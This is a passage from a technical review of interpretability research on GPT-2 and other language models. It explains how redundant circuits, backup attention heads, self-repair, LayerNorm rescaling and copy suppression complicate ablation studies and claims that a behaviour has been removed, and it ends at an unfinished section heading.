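- Linear estimation uses gradients to approximate the effect of every edge while all the others are intact. Each OR edge appears to do nothing, so it finds none of them.
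- Differentiable masking trains an adjustable weight for each edge and rewards small circuits. It keeps one OR edge, and the starting values of the weights decide which.

Chen and colleagues propose running noising and denoising together. An edge that only noising finds is an AND edge, one that only denoising finds is an OR edge, and one that both find is an ADDER edge. This adds little computation, because it avoids searching through combinations of edges. But the labels are reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method mislabels them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges.

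### Tests in GPT-2 small

They tried this on three tasks in GPT-2 small: the Mary-and-John task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and completing sentences such as "Many girls insulted" with the pronoun that agrees, "themselves". For each task they used one search method of each kind and circuits of six sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

Deleting a circuit found by the combined method did noticeably more damage than deleting one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was widest for linear estimation, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With differentiable masking and 5,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, pairs of noising circuits differed in about 510 more edges on average than pairs of combined circuits. This fits the idea that noising selects arbitrarily among interchangeable edges.

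With greedy search and masking, however, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. It also matters for verifying removal, because faithfulness, the most common score, hardly distinguishes a circuit with all the duplicates from one with a single copy.

On the Mary-and-John task they also cut either one or two edges leading into the same receiver, and measured the change in the KL divergence of the output:

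- AND gates: cutting one edge changed the output about as much as cutting two.
- OR gates: cutting one edge had little effect.
- ADDER gates: cutting two edges had a much larger effect than cutting one.

The OR result is weaker evidence than it looks. An edge is labelled OR only if noising did not detect it, so the small effect of cutting it alone follows partly from the labelling. The similarity between the effects of one cut and two cuts at the AND gates is more informative, because the labelling doesn't guarantee it.

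Chen and colleagues compared the gates with the roles that Wang and colleagues had given to the heads in this circuit, to see what the gates connect. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, with help from previous-token heads and induction heads, which respond to repeated patterns. S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while negative name-mover heads push towards the wrong name.

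The OR gates almost exclusively joined inputs with the same role. For example, an S-inhibition head received OR edges from several induction heads. The AND gates usually joined inputs with different roles, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that an induction head needs together. OR gates also tended to connect components in nearby layers. If these patterns hold more widely, nearby components with the same role are a good place to look for duplicates of a route someone wants to delete. So far the evidence comes from one task, one small model and circuits found by one search method.

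The proportions of the gates depend on the method used to find them, so they do not show how redundant the model is. Greedy search gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while linear estimation and masking gave far fewer OR edges. Masking also gave few AND edges, because it scores each edge separately and an AND gate's effect is divided among several edges. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and single ablations do detect their components because the effects add up.

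### A formula for the interaction

Real components are rarely perfect gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) replaces the three categories with a number that measures how much one component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network.

Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt and $M$ a component. $Y(a)$ is the output score on the clean prompt, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score when the model runs on the clean prompt but $M$ has its corrupted activation. Noising measures the natural indirect effect, or NIE:

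$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, or PIE:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

(Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001, used it for the quantity that is here called PIE.) Subtracting one from the other leaves the interaction, INT:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

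For component A in each of the three gates, with B as the rest of the network, the values are:

| Gate | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

In an OR gate, ablating A while B is on has an effect of 0, which is the sum of A's effect when B is off (1) and the interaction between them (−1). In an AND gate, the same ablation has an effect of 1, all of it from the interaction, because A does nothing when B is off.

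A second identity shows why redundancy makes INT negative. The total effect of switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, which is the change when everything except $M$ becomes clean. For the OR gate, this sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each route can produce the whole effect alone, so PIE and the pure direct effect together count it twice, and INT subtracts the extra count.

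### Why a transformer always has a bypass

INT compares $M$ with its bypass, everything that carries information past $M$ to later layers. Every component in a transformer has a bypass because the residual stream continues around it. For an attention head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Patching $M$ changes only what $M$ adds. Later components process the sum of $M$'s contribution and the bypass nonlinearly, so their response to one can depend on the other.

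Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large the interaction can be. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in $M$'s output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ the change in the bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output score. Then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, a measure of curvature, over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore zero if $M$ or the bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the effects of the two changes, as they do when $\Psi$ is a straight-line function.

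This explains why the choice of prompts matters so much. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of GPT-2 small by NIE and again by PIE, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Task and type of corruption | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
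| Mary and John, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (the task with years) | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The correlations on the last two tasks were even lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for Mary and John in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

Choosing very similar prompts just to make the two rankings agree would be a mistake. With swapped names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so most of the components that detect repetition behave the same way in both runs. All four induction heads then fall outside the top 26 in a noising ranking. With three unrelated names, one of those heads ranks second. A small INT can mean either that a component works independently of the others or that the prompts did not test the dependence.

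Artificial test models have a related weakness. Tracr compiles a known program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use the resulting models to check circuit-finding methods. In 99 of 129 such models, INT was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method can do well on them without being tested on redundancy.

### What the rankings get wrong

Individual heads in GPT-2 small show both kinds of error. In the following figures, which are in units of logit difference, "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144:

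| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run (denoising) does more to recover the right answer than restoring any other head, but ablating it in a clean run lowers the model's score by only 0.294. Ablating head 9.6 even improves the score, so a researcher who ranked heads by single ablations would put one of the three name movers near the bottom. Denoising underrates heads 5.5 and 4.11 instead, because they do almost nothing unless other parts of the circuit are also working.

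A negative INT shows that a single ablation understates what a component can do, but not which other components compensate for its loss. Some heads with negative INT did not become more important after the name movers were removed, while other heads with an INT near zero did, including several backup name-mover heads. Positive values are ambiguous too. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive INT, but ablating an S-inhibition head makes the induction heads matter less and the negative name movers less harmful.

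### Splitting up a joint effect

To find which components overlap, one has to ablate them together. Let $Y(S)$ be the score after ablating every component in the set $S$, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the intact model's score. The cross-interaction of A and B is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\emptyset)$$

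The cross-interaction is 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 for an OR gate, where A and B are redundant, and 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 for an AND gate. These signs are the reverse of those for INT because INT measures how A's effect changes when the rest of the network goes from corrupted to clean, while the cross-interaction measures how it changes when B goes from clean to ablated.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a real example from the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers are numbered from MLP0. Ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107. The difference of 0.216, called the cross-interaction, shows that the two layers partly duplicate each other. Each of these layers also had a negative cross-interaction with MLP0, as one would expect if they depend on its output.

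With more than two components, there is an interaction term for every pair, every triple and every larger group. The total effect of ablating a set $C$ is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

$$\text{xINT}(T) = -\sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, Y(R)$$

This is a Möbius decomposition. The alternating signs subtract everything that smaller groups already account for, so each term contains only the effect that first appears at that group size.

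Three parallel routes show why it is not enough to test pairs. Suppose any one of A, B and C can produce the behaviour. Ablating one has no effect and neither does ablating two, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. Ablating all three stops the behaviour, and the whole effect is in the three-way term:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B,C) = -(0 - 3 + 3 - 1) = 1$$

If $n$ components are perfect duplicates, the whole effect is in the $n$-way interaction term, and ablating fewer than $n$ of them shows no effect.

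*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a function that reports whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. If the unknown inputs are random, knowing one or two inputs does not help predict the output, but knowing all three is enough to determine it. Some standard scores for pairs are zero for this function. Others divide the three-way effect among the pairs, so it looks like an interaction between two inputs.

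They also measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. Head 4.11 contributed −0.02 on its own but 0.44 in its most favourable combination. The strongest redundancy was between a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which have different roles. This is an exception to the pattern in Chen and colleagues' OR gates, so searching for duplicates only among components with the same role could miss some.

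In practice, researchers can treat only about ten heads this way. The full circuit has 26 heads, which gives about 67 million interaction terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction need too much computation for current models. Searches that need less computation have to start from a guess. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for instance, starts from a set of components that researchers have already removed and looks for others that have become important after the removal.

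### When removing more does less damage

Ablating more components can do less damage. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts and replaced attention heads' outputs with those from sentences with three unrelated names. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain the gap between the averages.

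Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two changes, −2.52.

If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the model without the circuit has a difference of about −1.2 and gives the wrong name the higher logit, while the model without any attention heads is close to zero and gives both names about the same logit. The extra ablation restores part of the score but probably not the right answer, so the higher score does not mean that the model can do the task without attention heads.

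Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they cut edges instead of heads, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). On both the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt but not when they set them to zero, so the result depends partly on the ablation method. They suspected that the method was picking up peculiarities of the test data.

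Another test checks whether anything relevant to the task remains after the circuit is removed. If nothing does, the damaged model's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the intact model's score. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed this test, but the circuits for Mary and John, greater-than and the completion of Python documentation did not. This suggests that some relevant information remained in the rest of the network. It does not prove that another route to the behaviour exists, since both models might, for example, assign some names a higher probability in any sentence.

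The effect of a partial ablation is also hard to predict in other models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five heads that behave most like induction heads in each of several models destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. In GPT-2 large, ablating a whole community of 184 heads destroyed 108.5% of the gain. That ablation also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so general damage may account for some of the excess over 100%.

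These results cast doubt on a common way of scoring completeness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the score as

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit ablated}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{intact}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

where $m$ is performance on the task. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it is supposed to be as bad as removing everything. With the figures for GPT-2 small's attention heads, the 26-head circuit would score about −0.29, which is below the supposed minimum. A score near 0 could then hide a mixture of components that still support the behaviour and components that work against it.

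For a claim of removal, the more serious possibility is that a further change brings the behaviour back. Suppose component A produces a behaviour and component B could also produce it, but component C suppresses B. Ablating A stops the behaviour, and it will be absent in every test of the ablated network. If C is also ablated, B becomes active and the behaviour returns. Finding that ablating A is enough to stop the behaviour therefore does not show that it will still be enough after other parts of the network change. Likewise, the behaviour's survival after ablating both A and C does not show that it would survive ablating A alone.

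## Backup heads and self-repair in language models

The best-documented backups in a language model are those for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. The task is formally called indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word, "Mary", is the indirect object of the sentence. A simple way to solve it is to list the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads for each of these steps, and discovered the backups while checking the last step.

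### Three name movers and eight backups

An attention head gives a weight to each earlier token and copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights, which are the tokens it "attends" to. The three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

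"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated all three name movers at once to make sure that it had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. The paper then searched again for heads that wrote directly to the output and labelled the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mostly copied "John". A search of the intact model for heads that copy "Mary" would probably have missed some of them.

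### The hand-off in numbers

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports what the other heads did after zero ablation of the three name movers. The figures for heads are direct contributions, the amount each group adds to the logit difference through its own output rather than through later components. The last row is the whole model's logit difference.

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
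| 3 name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| 8 backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Whole model | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The backups' contribution to the right answer tripled. Head 10.6, for example, went from 0.07 to 0.21. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed slightly more, from negative to positive, so the documented backups account for just under half of the compensation among heads.

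The backups matter more as more name movers are removed. With all the name movers in place, ablating one backup lowers the logit difference by 0.046 on average. This drop grows to 0.059 after one name mover is removed, 0.083 after two and 0.102 after three, while the drop from ablating random heads stays close to zero. The researchers also ablated the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their intact outputs, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers without freezing the backups. The extra drop is only about half of the 1.113 that the backups had gained, perhaps because other components compensated in turn.

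"Backup" may be the wrong word for some of the eight backup heads, which are in layers 9 to 11. A head in layer 9 cannot respond to the loss of a name mover, because no name mover is in an earlier layer and heads in the same layer work in parallel. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that the compensation comes from a coupling already active in the intact model.

Ablating the two groups together shows how much they overlap:

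| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint ablation does 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven separate effects added up. If we treat each of the two groups as a single component, their cross-interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect.

Even then, the logit difference is still about 1.27 and accuracy on the task is 71%. The eleven heads are therefore not a cut set (a set of components whose joint removal stops every route to a behaviour). Wang and colleagues also found signs of further redundancy. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst sets left the logit differences of the two 3.09 apart, even though the circuit already included the backup heads.

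### Direct and total effects

The name movers have a large effect by one measure and a small effect by another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define both. For a component $Z$ and an output score $Y$:

$$\text{total effect} = Y(Z \text{ ablated}) - Y(\text{intact})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(Z \text{ ablated, all else held at its intact values}) - Y(\text{intact})$$

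An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, because later components recompute their outputs. To find the direct effect, one multiplies the component's own output by the matrix $W_U$, which converts it into logits, and keeps the final normalisation fixed. The total effect is then the direct effect plus all the changes in what later components contribute. McGrath and colleagues call the sum of those changes the compensatory effect. The direct effect of removing a component is minus its original contribution to the logits, but many researchers drop the minus sign, as does the rest of this section.

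McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect alone. One would expect it to do more, since it also deprives later components of input. Two toy models show how this could happen. Let $x$ be a component whose normal value is $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component.

- **Erasure:** $f = -x$. The output is 0 whether or not $x$ is ablated.
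- **Self-repair:** $f = 0$ if $x$ has its normal value, and $f = u$ if it does not. The output is always $u$.

In both the self-repair and erasure models, $x$ has a direct effect but no total effect. Self-repair produces the behaviour through another path in the network when $x$ is removed, whereas erasure cancels the contribution of $x$ before it reaches the output, so there is nothing to replace.

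### The Hydra effect

The name comes from the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers, on 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.
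2. Replace one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and average over 15 such replacements to reduce noise.
3. Record the direct effects of all the later layers again.
4. Add up the changes to get the compensatory effect.

In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute much more. The other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which tend to lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

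At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past layer 13. The size of the direct effect best predicted the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. But almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers that erased less, not from other attention heads taking over. The 70% and 92% figures therefore do not measure how often a model has a spare route to a fact.

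### Self-repair on ordinary text

Single tasks and whole layers might both be special cases. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text, in models that included GPT-2, several sizes of Pythia and Llama-7B. For most of the smaller models they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text. They defined

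$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and that ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously from token to token. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original direct effect on another token, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the effect of ablation. A single figure such as "70% repaired" would therefore be wrong as a description of late heads in these models.

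In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair. This model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, and something else must have caused the repair.

### Rescaling by LayerNorm

The final normalisation step, usually LayerNorm, divides the model's final vector by a number $S$ proportional to the vector's length before the model converts the vector into logits. Researchers often treat $S$ as a constant, but an ablation changes it.

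Let $r$ be the final vector and $L$ the direction that corresponds to the correct token, so that the correct logit is $r \cdot L / S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes $r$ by $\Delta h$ and $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is $(r \cdot L + \Delta h \cdot L)/S'$. Since $r \cdot L = S \times \text{logit}$ and $\Delta h \cdot L = S \times \Delta\text{DE}$, subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

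The first term is the repair. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. $S'$ is then smaller than $S$, and everything that remains is scaled up by $S/S'$. With a correct logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% increase in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect.

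Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For this reason, they suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

Across models, LayerNorm makes up for an estimated 30% or so of a head's direct effect. This figure is rough because the raw percentages were so extreme that each token's value was capped between 0 and 100%. The paper notes that the result could almost be read as "LayerNorm repair exceeds the direct effect in 30% of cases".

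LayerNorm rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor, so it can hide a loss in the score but can hardly change which token comes first. It is therefore not a second route to a behaviour. It also does not explain the IOI backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* fixed the LayerNorm divisors at their values in the intact model, and the eight backups still kept about 81% of the growth in their ablation effects.

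### Anti-erasure and copy suppression

McGrath and colleagues saw a response called anti-erasure in late MLP layers. Suppose that a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reacts to the head by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. The $0.7x$ difference counts as self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda traced much of this self-repair to a small number of neurons. When they ablated a late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens, so deleting a fixed handful could not turn off the repair. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the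 layer also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

Some attention heads do something similar. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that Wang and colleagues had called negative name movers. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict a word that is already in the text, here "love".
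2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

A version of the head that could do only this kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so head 10.7 suppresses that prediction even though it is correct. Ablating the name movers leaves head 10.7 with less to suppress. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair by attention heads on this task, which would explain much of the shift among the 133 other heads in the table above.

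When a name mover head copies "Mary", suppression heads attend more to "Mary" and lower its logit, while backup heads attend less to "Mary" and raise its logit less. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, and both changes raise the logit of "Mary".

The two kinds of head also seem to depend on different signals. When McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output to remove the direction that directly promotes "Mary", most of the backups hardly reacted. Those backups must be responding to something else in the output, but the researchers could not say what.

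*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports similar repair in other models (Pythia, OPT and Llama) after the removal of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. The removed heads contributed different amounts in each model, so the strength of the repair is not comparable between models. In Pythia-410M, the net contribution of the backups rose as the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, while copy suppression fell almost to zero. The researchers also deleted the retrieval heads' direct contribution from only the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads then suppressed less, but the backups did not become more active, so the signal that activates the backups probably takes a less direct path.

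### Why self-repair might exist

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favors networks that can work without any one part. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, but Chinchilla was trained without it and still shows self-repair. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still strengthen it. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the Pythia models also represent input and output tokens differently from GPT-2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout.

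Networks are never ablated in normal use, so the ability to compensate for an ablation seems like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, a kind of "natural dropout" that would favour networks with spare components. However, networks can become robust to some kinds of damage without encountering that damage in training. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, and the models could still continue some sequences correctly after the researchers corrupted part of the input. Garg and Beck regard this as a separate problem from repair after an ablation.

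Some self-repair may have no purpose. LayerNorm rescaling, for example, follows from the arithmetic of the model. Copy suppression seems to be useful on ordinary text, apart from any role in self-repair. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues think that such heads may form to limit overconfidence or naive copying, but they did not test how the heads arise during training.

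To explain backup heads, Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer's input is a rough estimate of the answer and the layer's update tends to reduce the remaining error. On this view, an early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. Several later heads can do the task, and the first to do it also writes a "done" signal that keeps the others inactive. If an experimenter ablates that head, the "done" signal never appears and a later head does the task.

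They offer three pieces of evidence:

- The IOI backups do copy names on more general text, so they are ordinary name movers that happen to be quiet on this task.
- The backups also start copying names if one gives them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.
- Some heads become weaker when one adds their own output back to their input, as if it carried the information that the task is complete. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium is an example.

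Rushing and Nanda found anecdotal evidence that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired, which counts against the hypothesis. They also found that some circuits need several steps in a fixed order, which is hard to spread over interchangeable heads. The hypothesis fits name copying well, but it probably does not explain everything called self-repair.

Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to produce backups that were perfect duplicates. They thought it more likely that components with different overall jobs would overlap on a narrow task. If so, many backups would also have other jobs, and deleting them all to remove one behaviour could damage others.

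### What a small ablation effect can hide

The backup heads, like the name movers, can play a large role even when ablating them has a small effect. Removing all eight backups from the intact model lowers performance by 0.30, but removing them after the name movers are gone lowers it by about 1.02.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than it sounds. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so the important ones should still stand out even if ablation understates their effects. Borderline components are most at risk of being misclassified. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain the intact model, but less reassuring if it is to remove a behaviour.

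Measuring direct effects as well would partly help. A component with a large direct effect but a small total effect suggests that other components compensate for its loss. But a dormant backup also has a small direct effect, and early layers often have large total effects with almost no direct effect because they act through later components.

The amount of self-repair is also a poor guide to whether a second route exists, because it combines LayerNorm rescaling, weaker opposition from later components, and real replacement of the removed component. To separate these effects, one can hold the normalisation fixed and measure how each later component's contribution to the answer changes. A component whose contribution goes from −0.7 to 0 has stopped opposing the answer, while one that goes from 0 to 0.7 has started to produce it and would also have to be removed.

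## Whether compensation is switched on by ablation or was present all along

A component's contribution can rise after an ablation for two reasons. The component may be a backup that is inactive while the primary component works and becomes active when the primary fails, as in preemption. Or it may have opposed the primary all along, and removing the primary ends that opposition. A single ablation can't easily distinguish the two, because it compares only two states of the network and the contribution rises in both cases.

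In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that self-repair has a single clear mechanism, released opposition. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have one. The new paper tests the proposed mechanism by turning the primary's signal down in steps instead of deleting it.

### The dose axis

In the experiments, four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judge statements as true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted, as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Paris" do. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They scored each verdict by its margin, the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones.

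In each model, one or two "core" neurons account for about half of the verdict. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement cuts the margin by 53% to 57%.

Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m = (a+a')/2$ and their difference is $\Delta = a' - a$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

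- At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron has its normal activation.
- At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint value on both statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false.
- At $\lambda = -1$ it has the partner's activation and signals the opposite verdict.

Any ablation that sets the neuron to a value $v$ also falls on this axis, at $\lambda(v) = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation then gives two doses that the experimenter did not choose. The dose on the true statement is −2, which is beyond a full swap. The dose on the false statement is +2, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it normally does.

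Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but on some pairs the dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements is roughly equally likely to give a dose of +1 or −1. This variation in dose might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but the paper does not test this on ordinary text, where a sentence has no obvious partner to define the dose.

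### A second intervention inside the first

To find out what another component $r$ does at a given dose, the researchers nest one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at dose $\lambda$, and save $r$'s activation.
3. Repeat step 1, but give $r$ the saved activation.
4. Subtract the new margin from the first.

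The result, $E_r(\lambda)$, is positive if $r$ supports the correct verdict at that dose and negative if $r$ opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so the loss from disturbing the core itself cancels out. The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the core has the same activation on both statements, so $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes from information that reached it by other routes. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly $r$ responds to the core. A component with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's support for it increases.

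One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". The researchers fitted a slope of −0.727, with an own term of −0.332 on true statements and −0.103 on false ones. The law then gives these contributions, in units of logit difference:

| Dose on the core | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.06 | −0.83 |
| 0 (neutral) | −0.33 | −0.10 |
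| −1 (full swap) | +0.40 | +0.62 |

When the core goes from intact to neutral, the neuron's contribution rises by 0.73. The neuron still counts against the right verdict, only less, but a before-and-after comparison would make the rise look like compensation. The contribution becomes positive when the core is at −1 because the core then signals the wrong verdict, so opposing it favors the right one.

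The measured contributions at −1 were +0.47 and +0.61, close to the line. In the intact model, the contribution on false statements was −0.72, also close to the line, but on true statements it was −1.42, clearly stronger opposition than the line predicts.

### How well the law holds

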